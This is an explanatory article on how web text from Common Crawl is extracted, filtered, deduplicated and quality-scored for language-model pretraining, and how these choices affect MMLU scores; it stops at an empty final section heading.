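# Filtering web text for language-model pretraining, and what it does to MMLU scores

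## Background: pretraining on web text, and what MMLU measures

Data filtering for language models means selecting a small part of an enormous collection of web pages to train a model on. Developers do it because the choice of text changes how much the finished model knows. They usually check the result with multiple-choice exams, the best known of which is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. If models trained on the filtered text score higher on MMLU, most developers conclude that the filter selected better text, but whether they are right depends on what the filter let through.

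### Pretraining

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training means running real text through the model and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the training procedure minimises

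L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the average surprise per token. Nobody tells the model which facts matter. But a model that has stored the name of Mongolia's capital will be less surprised by the end of a sentence about Mongolia's capital, so facts accumulate as a by-product of prediction. The same skill covers almost any task on text, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain: one writes an opening whose natural continuation is the answer, such as an English sentence followed by "translated to French is". Developers call this stage pretraining, and they call its product, before any tuning to follow instructions, a base model.

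The cost of pretraining is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice that. This gives

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. One of the standard training runs that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up for comparing datasets has 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. So C = 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (1.38 × 10¹¹), or about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, which takes roughly 3,700 hours of work by an H100, a data-center chip. The content of the text appears nowhere in the formula. A token of spam costs exactly as much as a token of an anatomy textbook, and that is the economic argument for filtering.

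### Common Crawl, and why most of it goes in the bin

Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers web data they could not afford to collect themselves. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB uncompressed, and about 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the archive (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl says the whole archive holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl also cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least 64% of them.

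A saved web page contains menus, cookie notices and other boilerplate along with what its author wrote, and the web also contains a lot of gibberish and duplicate text. Penedo and colleagues note that training on such material can make a model worse, but that a filter can also remove so much that too little text remains to train on.

Li and colleagues gathered everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023 into a pool (the body of text from which a filter selects) of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They kept 1.4% of the documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large Chinese open-weight models, reports a training corpus of a little over 32 trillion tokens, including code, mathematics and long documents as well as web pages. The pool was more than seven times that size, so even a developer with a very large budget has to select some of the text and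 leave out the rest.

Developers select the text in stages. They extract the readable text from each page's HTML and keep the languages they want. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules such as a limit on repeated lines, remove obvious junk, and deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A small model called a quality classifier then scores each document, and developers keep the best-scoring ones. Li and colleagues found this step to be the key to a good training set. Some developers also decontaminate the text by finding and removing test questions.

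### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in September 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Models by then had been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, yet existing tests mostly covered common sense and reading comprehension. MMLU was meant to measure what a model had learned in pretraining. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects range from Elementary Mathematics to Professional Law. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, but Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, count 14,042 in the test set used today.

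The following question, slightly condensed, is from MMLU's Professional Medicine subject. A 33-year-old man has his thyroid removed because of cancer, and the surgeon has to tie off several bleeding vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards his blood calcium is low. Which damaged vessel explains this?

- (A) a branch of the costocervical trunk
- (B) a branch of the external carotid artery
- (C) a branch of the thyrocervical trunk
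- (D) a tributary of the internal jugular vein

The answer is C. That artery feeds the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium.

The model usually sees five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question with its options, then the word "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely one as the model's answer. This procedure has hardly changed in six years. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on a small, fully open model, describes the same five examples and the same scoring method.

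Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. They estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they call an educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. Its three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%.

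In the data behind *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which omits one miscellaneous subject, MMLU's subjects range from 91 to 1,534 questions, with a median of 173. A score pooled over all questions therefore gives the largest subject about as much weight as fifteen of the smallest combined. A filter that favors that subject will look better than it is.

Paquin and Jain used the answers of 1,000 open models to jointly estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model, a standard method in research on human exams. They conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts and only secondarily reasoning. About 78% of the questions lie outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and a model's overall rank follows its score on those questions more closely than its score on the technical ones. This argument relies rather heavily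 on technical subjects as a stand-in for reasoning. In the same data, ability on the two groups of questions correlates at 0.965, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other. It still seems safe to say that a high score requires a great many facts, which a base model can only have learned from its training text.

Some MMLU questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. They released the 5,700 results as MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The faults are concentrated in certain subjects, such as Virology, where 57% of the checked questions had one, most often a wrong answer key. In Formal Logic, one answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the second is the same formula with fewer brackets.

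Wrong answer keys are a smaller problem than they sound when comparing two training sets, because both models are scored against the same keys. If the affected questions add only noise, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to about 3.7. The exception is when a training set contains the wrong keys themselves.

### A worn-out test that still works on small models

MMLU is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The two base models in *DeepSeek-V4* score 88.7% and 90.1%, against 87.8% for their predecessor, and the better one scores 90.8% on MMLU-Redux. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts MMLU among the tests on which the best systems match or exceed the human level. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, the top 15 models all scored above 87% in early 2026.

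However, developers test filters on small models that are cheap to train, not on frontier models. They run data ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models on different datasets and compare the results. These small models still have plenty of room to improve on MMLU. In *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), the two base models trained alone on about 805 billion tokens scored 54.0% and 50.9%. When Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens each, drawn from two different filtered datasets, one scored 37.3% and the other 50.8%. That 13.5-point gap is far larger than any difference MMLU can now show between leading models.

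MMLU scores also have a floor of about 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports 25.9% for a base model trained on 400 billion tokens, and 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model trained on ten times as many. If models trained on two different datasets both score 26%, their scores don't show which dataset is better. Developers can raise scores above the floor by using a larger model, training for longer, or switching from the letter format described above to the cloze format, which uses the probability the model assigns to the answer's text.

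Penedo and colleagues chose MMLU and their other tests with such problems in mind. They wanted scores above chance that rose steadily during training and varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset.

Small models are useful for comparing datasets only if the ranking of datasets stays similar as model size increases. Li and colleagues checked this for ten ways of building a dataset. Scores from models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.92 with scores from models with 6.9 billion, and scores from models with 412 million correlated at 0.89. The scores were averages over 22 tests other than MMLU, so the result is only indirect evidence about MMLU.

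### Contamination, and four points to explain

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or their equivalents, in the training text. It can be deliberate. Critics suggested in 2025 that Meta had trained its Llama 4 model on test data, though Stanford HAI records that Meta disputed this. Contamination can also happen by accident with web text, and MMLU is highly vulnerable because its questions were on public websites before MMLU existed, and anyone has been able to post copies of the test since 2020.

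Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions. If it had, the wording of those questions should be unusually predictable to the model, and it should also tend to answer them correctly. Across the 57 subjects, they instead found a negative correlation (−0.43) between predictability and accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples. They also noted that most of their sources put questions and answers on separate pages. This evidence is fairly reassuring about exact copies in GPT-3's training data, but much less so about models trained on later crawls.

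More worryingly, Gema and colleagues found that in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some newer models agreed with the official key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model is unlikely to match a wrong key by knowing the subject. But some of the faulty questions are merely unclear, and a capable model can still guess the intended answer.

Filtering web text for educational content appears to raise MMLU scores. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. The MMLU score was 33% with text from their general web dataset and 37% with text from FineWeb-Edu, the part of that dataset that a classifier had rated as educational. The amount of compute was the same, so the text made the difference, but we can't tell from the scores alone how it did so.

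The filtered text may contain more knowledge, such as more pages on which arteries feed the parathyroid glands. A model that gained its four points this way should also be better at answering a patient's question. Educational pages also contain many quizzes and worked problems, so a model trained on them may have become better at answering exam questions without learning any more medicine. A third possibility is that the training text may have included the question about the man with low calcium, along with its answer, in which case the gain would not carry over outside the test.

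A leak of about 840 questions, or 6% of the test, would be enough to produce the whole improvement if the model memorised the answers. Four points on 14,042 questions is about 560 more correct answers. A model that already gets a third of the questions right gains, on average, two thirds of a correct answer for each answer it memorises.

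## Extracting, cleaning and deduplicating the crawl

The cleaning steps before the quality classifier remove far more documents than the classifier does. They also affect which exam questions reach the model, mostly by accident.

### From HTML to text

Common Crawl publishes each crawl as WARC files, which hold the raw HTML, and as WET files, which hold text already extracted from it. WET files save a lot of work, and several well-known open datasets started from them, including C4, which Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl. But they also contain a lot of text besides the main article. *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, Shankar's lecture on how the DataComp-LM dataset came about, shows two versions of a 1990 New York Times piece on antiques markets. The WET version begins with a site index, a list of newspaper sections and a login link. The version from resiliparse, a program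 that extracts text from raw HTML, has almost none of this.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of extracting text. They applied the same heuristic filters to each version and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. They scored the models on CORE, an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. The model trained on WET text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for text extracted with resiliparse and 24.5 for text extracted with trafilatura. They chose resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as trafilatura and led to nearly the same score. Penedo and colleagues also found that trafilatura gave clearly better results than WET text, and they used it to build FineWeb.

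These extractors all use hand-written rules. An older one, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, the share of its text inside links, and how often common words like "the" occur. Navigation menus are usually short, consist mostly of links and contain few common words, so jusText removes them. Trafilatura has more elaborate rules and is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, while resiliparse applies simple patterns to the HTML tags, which makes it fast.

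The choice of extractor, which for a while looked like a matter of speed, also affects which pages survive filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the full DataComp-LM procedure, including the classifier, on text from resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. Average scores were about the same, but 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one of the three extractors. The filters work only on the extracted text, so a good page can fail when one extractor garbles it but pass when another is used. Pooling the surviving pages gave up to 71% more tokens at the same average score, or 58% more after another round of deduplication.

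The extractors also differ a lot on particular kinds of content, which an average over standard tests does not show. Li, Gardner and colleagues added pages with data tables to the training mix and tested the model on questions about tables. It scored 11.9% when resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which generally deletes tables.

*FLUX* (2026) reports a sharper trade-off between the amount of text extracted and the trained model's score. From the same 10,000 WARC files, trafilatura produced 35.5 billion English tokens and resiliparse 54.6 billion. The model trained on trafilatura's text scored higher (43.3% against 40.9%), but extraction took seven times as long. A developer who is short of text therefore has a reason to prefer resiliparse, while one with plenty may do better with trafilatura.

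All of these tools read only HTML. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* recovers about 3 trillion tokens (a fifth of the size of FineWeb) from PDF files, which earlier datasets built from Common Crawl had mostly ignored.

### Language and fixed rules

Next, a small classifier, usually built with the fastText library, estimates each document's language. Penedo and colleagues kept documents with an English score of at least 0.65. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset of 3 trillion tokens, reports a looser threshold of 0.5 that still removed 62% of the web text by size.

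Much less web text is available in languages other than English. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, reports that language filtering cut one crawl from 2.3 billion documents to 19.2 million. Line, document, URL and profanity filters then reduced that to 3.6 million, or 0.16% of the crawl.

Many of the heuristic filters in use come from two older projects. One is Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, whose developers wrote rules to remove repetitive documents. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the thresholds. The rules remove a document if more than 30% of its lines are copies of other lines in it, or if its most common pair of words makes up more than 20% of all its word pairs. The limits for runs of three and four words are 18% and 16%. A page that only repeats "Buy now!" would fail these tests. Other Gopher rules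 require a reasonable number of words and some common function words, which removes pages that only list image file names.

C4, the other project, deletes any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark or that mentions JavaScript or cookie policies. It also drops whole documents that are very short, contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or contain a curly bracket. The bracket rule was a crude way to catch stray code, and it also removes pages that teach programming.

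Penedo and colleagues tested these rules on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The punctuation rule helped the most of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The remaining rules together removed about 7% and helped more, so FineWeb uses those instead.

That decision also affects exam questions. For example, one MMLU question is about a man whose blood calcium is low after thyroid surgery, and its four answer options are noun phrases with no full stop. If a web page put each option on its own line, C4's punctuation rule would delete all four and leave the question without answers, whereas a pipeline without the rule would keep them.

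### How MinHash finds near-copies

The same press release may appear on 500 sites, each with its own header and footer. Exact matching misses such copies, and comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash gets around both problems. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Split each document into 5-grams, which are overlapping runs of five words. "The surgeon ties off several bleeding vessels" has three of them.
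2. Apply a hash function, which turns each 5-gram into a fixed but random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number. Do this with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers now stand for the document.
3. Cut the 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8.
4. Count two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.
5. Put documents linked by such matches into one cluster, even if some of them match only through a third document. Keep one at random and delete the rest.

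This works because a random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the different 5-grams in the two documents. The documents have the same minimum exactly when the 5-gram with the smallest number occurs in both. The probability of this is their similarity s, defined as the number of different 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either.

All 8 numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s⁸. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. So the probability that MinHash flags the pair is

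P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

If two documents have a similarity of s = 0.8, the probability that they match in a given band is s⁸, or 0.168. They have an 83.2% chance of not matching in that band and a 7.6% chance of matching in none of the 14, so MinHash detects the pair with a probability of 92%.

More hash functions give a sharper cutoff. RefinedWeb, the 2023 dataset that FineWeb took as its model, used 9,000 of them in 450 bands of 20. The same reasoning gives these probabilities of a match:

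| Similarity s | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Penedo and colleagues accepted the less sharp cutoff because it needed about one-eightieth as many hashes, although it counts 5% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.5 as duplicates.

A similarity of 0.75 is a strict requirement, because changing one word in the middle of a document alters five 5-grams. In a 1,000-word article, about 28 scattered one-word changes lower the similarity to 0.75. MinHash is therefore good at finding copies with a different footer but often misses paraphrases.

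### Removing more copies made the text worse

Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across 96 Common Crawl snapshots, expecting that removing more duplicates would give better results. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, deleting every document that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored barely better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

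To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a late 2013 snapshot. They trained another on text from the 460 billion tokens that the procedure had deleted, after removing duplicates within that part alone. The deleted text produced the better model. Samples of the surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and broken formatting.

Much of the poor quality of the text kept from older crawls comes from deduplicating the newest crawls first. Good pages tend to stay online, so Common Crawl collects them year after year, and deduplication removes the 2013 copies because newer ones are already in the dataset. The text left from 2013 never appeared in a later crawl, and much of it is spam.

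This can't be the full explanation, because the good pages still exist in the newer snapshots. But they now count for less. A page that appeared in 50 snapshots used to make up 50 documents. After global deduplication it makes up one, the same as a spam page that existed for a week, so the data no longer reflects the number of copies, which was a rough signal of quality.

Penedo and colleagues suspect that nearly all the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. This is consistent with an analysis by Zyphra, an AI company, which found that the large clusters in web datasets were mostly repeated advertisements and license templates. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's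 scores. Four gentler ways of deduplicating across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, lowered the scores.

I would not generalize this result to very large training runs, and the FineWeb paper itself supplies the reason. -

Duplicates are easy to miss when training on a small sample. If 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens each were exact copies of one another, a sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each page 1.75 times on average, which is harmless. A training run of 10 trillion tokens would include each page 50 times.

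*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes removing exact copies, then near-copies with MinHash, then passages repeated inside documents. The developers accept that this loses the information in how many copies each document had. They later repeat documents on purpose, choosing only high-quality ones.

### New rules from a bad dataset

After the failed experiment, Penedo and colleagues had two versions of the same 2013 snapshot and knew which was better. They used the pair to design new heuristic filters. For each version they computed more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and compared the histograms. They set thresholds where the worse version had a clear excess of documents. For example, documents in which less than 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse version.

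This gave 16 candidate rules. They tried each on a 2019 snapshot, training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens, and kept three. A document goes if

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removes 10.14% of tokens);
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.47%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%).

Anyone rebuilding the dataset should check these numbers against the released code, because the paper's appendix gives 1% for the duplicated-line threshold and 3.37% for the share of tokens the short-line rule removes.

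Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The method is sensible, but the choice among the 16 candidates seems partly due to luck, because their scores all fell between 42.0% and 42.9%. A rule against short average line length scored 42.12% in its full version and 42.93% in a version that removed half as many tokens. When two versions of the same rule differ by 0.8 points, a lead of 0.2 points over another rule is weak evidence that a rule is better.

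The new rules keep some exam pages and drop others. A page of questions like the one about low calcium, with each question and option on its own line, passes both tests because a fifth of its lines end in punctuation and every option is longer than 30 characters. The short-line rule drops a history quiz with dates as options because four out of five of its lines are short.

The C4 rules and these three cut FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to its final 15 trillion. It had started as 36 trillion tokens of English text that had passed the language check and the Gopher rules.

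### What remains, and what it does to MMLU

Li and colleagues reported what share of their pool survived each stage, which shows where the documents go:

| Stage | Documents left | Share of pool | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 200 billion | 100% | |
| After language check and heuristic filters | 39.8 billion | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| After deduplication | 27.4 billion | 13.7% | 69% |
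| After the quality classifier | 2.8 billion | 1.4% | 10% |

Shankar estimates that about 55% of documents fail the English check alone. Roughly another 10% are too short or too long, and 8% are repetitive.

For deduplication they used a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that records which runs of words have already appeared. The program looks up each paragraph's runs of 13 tokens and deletes the paragraph if more than 80% are already in the table. Shankar reports a comparison of small models in which the average score was 24.7 with no deduplication, 25.6 with MinHash and 26.8 with the Bloom filter. A combination of exact matching, MinHash and a method that deletes repeated passages also scored 26.8, but it removed many more tokens than the Bloom filter.

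To spread the work over many machines, Li and colleagues split the pool into parts and deduplicated each part separately, so copies in different parts survived. They found that running MinHash over the whole finished dataset would remove another 85% of it. Zyphra found a single cluster of nearly a million duplicate documents, apparently advertisements. The dataset still produced some of the best open models of 2024, which is more evidence that duplicates do little harm in training runs of this size.

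One deduplication setting seems to have had a large effect on MMLU. The Bloom filter does not check paragraphs below a minimum length. With the minimum at 5 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% on MMLU, and with the minimum at 13 it scored 44.3%. The average over other tests hardly changed (44.5 against 45.3). Shankar's explanation is that the lower setting deleted short but valid passages, such as list items in recipes and the options of multiple-choice questions. An option like "(D) None of the above" would have remained only on the first page where the filter found it.

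If Shankar's explanation is right, a cleaning step changed MMLU by 12 points largely by changing how many intact quizzes the model read, rather than how much medicine or law. Two other setups that spared short paragraphs or used MinHash instead support this explanation, scoring 43.6% and 44.4%, close to the better of the two runs. But those two runs also split the pool into different numbers of parts, and MMLU is very noisy at this scale. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on pooled text that differed only in which extractor's version they kept when a page had several, and one scored 33.6% and the other 43.5%.

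There is little evidence on how the other steps affect MMLU scores. In the 1.4-billion-parameter runs of Li, Gardner and colleagues, models trained on every dataset scored between 24.1% and 25.8%, which is what guessing would give. Even 7-billion-parameter models scored near 25% when Li and colleagues left out the quality classifier. Penedo and colleagues included MMLU as one of eight tests in their average, but cut it to 1,000 questions to save time. At a score of 30%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain from their three new rules combined.

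## Choosing a quality filter and the examples it learns from

The quality classifier that Li and colleagues used removed nine out of ten of the documents that reached it. To build a similar filter, a developer needs a method for scoring pages and a standard for good text, usually a set of example pages or a large model's ratings. Experiments suggest that the examples matter at least as much as the method, though papers on filtering tend to emphasize the method.

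### Four ways to score a page

Perplexity filters measure how well a small language model, the reference model, predicts each page. For a page of N tokens,

PPL = [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]^(−1/N).

Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the average surprise per token that pretraining minimizes. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. CCNet, a pipeline behind several older datasets, keeps pages with a low perplexity under a model of Wikipedia text, so it favors pages that read like an encyclopedia. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, in which the reference model learns from the web text itself and developers discard the pages furthest from the median in either direction. Garbled text tends to have a very high perplexity, while a page that repeats "Buy now!" two hundred times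 has a very low one because each repetition is easy to predict.

A fastText classifier doesn't predict text at all. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each pair of neighboring words, averages these vectors, and turns the average into a probability that the page is good:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n) / n

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here v₁ to v_n are the vectors for the page's words and word pairs, and w is a vector that sets how much each component counts. Training needs positive examples, which the developer regards as good text, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages. Training adjusts all the vectors, including w, until p is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones.

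Since w·h is the average of the products w·vᵢ, each word or word pair has the same weight on every page, and a page's score depends only on the average of these weights. An average weight of 2 gives p = 0.88, and an average of −2 gives p = 0.12. Li and colleagues rank the pages by p and keep a fixed share from the top.

This makes the classifier very fast, but it misses a lot. An anatomy page would get nearly the same score if someone shuffled its paragraphs or if it named the wrong artery as the one that feeds the parathyroid glands. The classifier can recognize the vocabulary and phrasing of an explanation but can't tell whether the explanation is right.

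A developer can also prompt a large language model to score each page, for example by rating its educational value from 0 to 5. Large models can follow an argument, but running them on a whole crawl would take far too much compute. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token it reads, so reading FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed of the 6.9-billion-parameter training run described at the start, that is about 1.4 million hours on an H100 chip.

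Developers therefore usually have the large model rate a sample and train a small model to imitate the ratings. The small model's input is often an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a whole text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e is a page's embedding, a linear regression predicts its rating as w·e + b, and training only has to find w and b. Penedo and colleagues used this method to score all of FineWeb in 6,000 H100 hours, less than half a percent of the GPU time the large model would have needed to read everything.

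Large models grade pages inconsistently, though this may matter less than one would expect. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares several models' ratings with human ones. Gemma-3-27B-IT was among the worst at matching the human annotators' grades, but did relatively well at putting pages in the same order. Only the order matters if a developer keeps the best 10% of pages, but if the developer keeps every page graded 3 or higher, a model that grades too high will let in too many.

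### DataComp-LM's comparison of filters

Li and colleagues tried seven filters on the same cleaned text and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on what each one kept. They scored the models on CORE, their average over 22 tests.

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank (keep the pages with the best links pointing to them) | 26.1 |
| SemDedup (remove pages with nearly the same meaning) | 27.1 |
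| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM (ask a model about each page) | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits (how confident a model is in its few best guesses) | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The learned filter that needed the least compute performed best, and three of the others did worse than no filter. The PageRank result shows that popular pages do not necessarily make good training text.

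The filters in the table differ in what they learned from as well as in method, so the table doesn't give a reliable ranking of methods. For example, the classifier on embeddings did badly here, but FineWeb-Edu's filter, the most popular of the same period, also works on embeddings and raises scores considerably. The comparison doesn't include MMLU, but models of this size would have scored near chance on it anyway.

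The more informative experiment kept the fastText classifier and changed only its positive examples. Li and colleagues trained each version on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive and half of them random pages from their own cleaned crawl. They tried four sets of positive examples:

- Wikipedia articles.
- OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
- A mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, which approximates what OpenAI used to filter the training data of GPT-3.
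- OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. OpenHermes 2.5 is a set of mostly machine-written instructions with answers, made for training chat assistants. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations.

They kept the top 10% of pages each time and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
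| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| GPT-3-style mix | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

CORE scores differ by up to 6.3 points depending on the examples, compared with 4.1 points between the best and worst filters in the earlier table. The models in the two experiments differ in size, so these ranges are only roughly comparable, but the choice of examples clearly matters. The MMLU scores are much weaker evidence, because three of the four are within about two points of guessing. I would not conclude from them that Wikipedia makes a better model for MMLU than the GPT-3-style mix does.

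The classifier uses its positive examples to find web pages with similar words and doesn't add the examples themselves to the training set. This may explain why Wikipedia did so badly even though it contains far more facts than ELI5, a forum for simple explanations. Pages that sound like Wikipedia may include a great many company profiles and short biographies, while pages that sound like ELI5 tend to explain something. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the winning set consists mainly of instructions and of questions with answers, with little encyclopedic or book-style prose. The tests also consist of questions with answers, so the filter may have scored higher partly because it selected text that resembles them.

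With 280 billion training tokens, models of this size begin to score well above chance on MMLU. Li and colleagues report that at this scale, scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filtering model. That is a very large effect for a classifier that only averages word weights. Some of it is probably noise, because Li, Gardner and colleagues later saw a ten-point gap between two nearly identical training sets.

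### Human judgment helped little

Li and colleagues found that human quality judgments had only limited value for identifying good training data. This is a concern for anyone who checks a filter by reading a few dozen of the pages it kept, as most developers do at first.

A likely reason is that a human reader judges one page at a time. A well-written restaurant review is a good page, but a model already trained on ten million of them learns very little from another. It may learn something new from a clumsy forum answer about calcium and the parathyroid glands. If this is right, agreement with human ratings, the measure used in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, shows that a filter has learned what people mean by quality, but not whether it will produce a better model.

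Human opinion did enter the winning filter indirectly, through Reddit votes. For the ELI5 examples, Li and colleagues kept only threads with at least three comments, a post score of zero or more, and a best comment with a score of at least five. These scores came from thousands of users judging whether an answer helped them understand something, which may be a better criterion than whether a page is high quality.

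### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues defined good text by describing it to a large model instead of collecting examples. They built their filter in five steps:

1. They drew 460,000 random pages from one early 2024 snapshot in FineWeb and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, rate the educational quality of each from 0 to 5. The prompt lists criteria, and the model adds up points as a page meets them. This worked better than the other prompt formats they tried.
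2. They computed an embedding of each page with an existing model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, whose parameters they left unchanged.
3. They fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of the ratings and used the other 50,000 to choose the best version.
4. They rounded each predicted rating to a whole number.
5. They kept every page with a rating of 3 or higher. Because of the rounding, a page needs a raw score of only about 2.5.

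This cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, or about 9%.

The prompt includes an instruction to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Without that instruction, Llama tended to give the highest ratings to very technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. This focus is slightly odd for a filter that became famous for its effect on MMLU, which includes professional medicine and law. A page for surgeons about the blood supply of the parathyroid glands could well get a lower rating than a page that explains to children what glands are.

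On the 50,000 held-out pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 at separating pages rated 3 or more from the rest. F1 combines the share of selected pages that are rated 3 or more with the share of all such pages that the classifier selects. The classifier is much worse at predicting the exact grade. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites an F1 score of 0.50 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier when averaged over the separate grades. Both scores use Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so they measure how closely the classifier matches Llama.

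In the test by Penedo and colleagues described earlier, FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. One would expect the larger gain on ARC because the prompt was about school knowledge.

The gain on MMLU also came early in training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens. On Matrix, the next-best open dataset on MMLU, the same model needed about 300 billion tokens to reach that score, which is about eight times as much training compute.

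The filter also has drawbacks. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise, because they wanted good scores on common-sense tests like HellaSwag as well. The filter raises the share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics, and lowers the share about entertainment, about travel, and about business, finance and law. The overall MMLU score rose even though the model was probably trained on less text about law, which is the topic of MMLU's largest subject, Professional Law.

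### Which of the two filters is better

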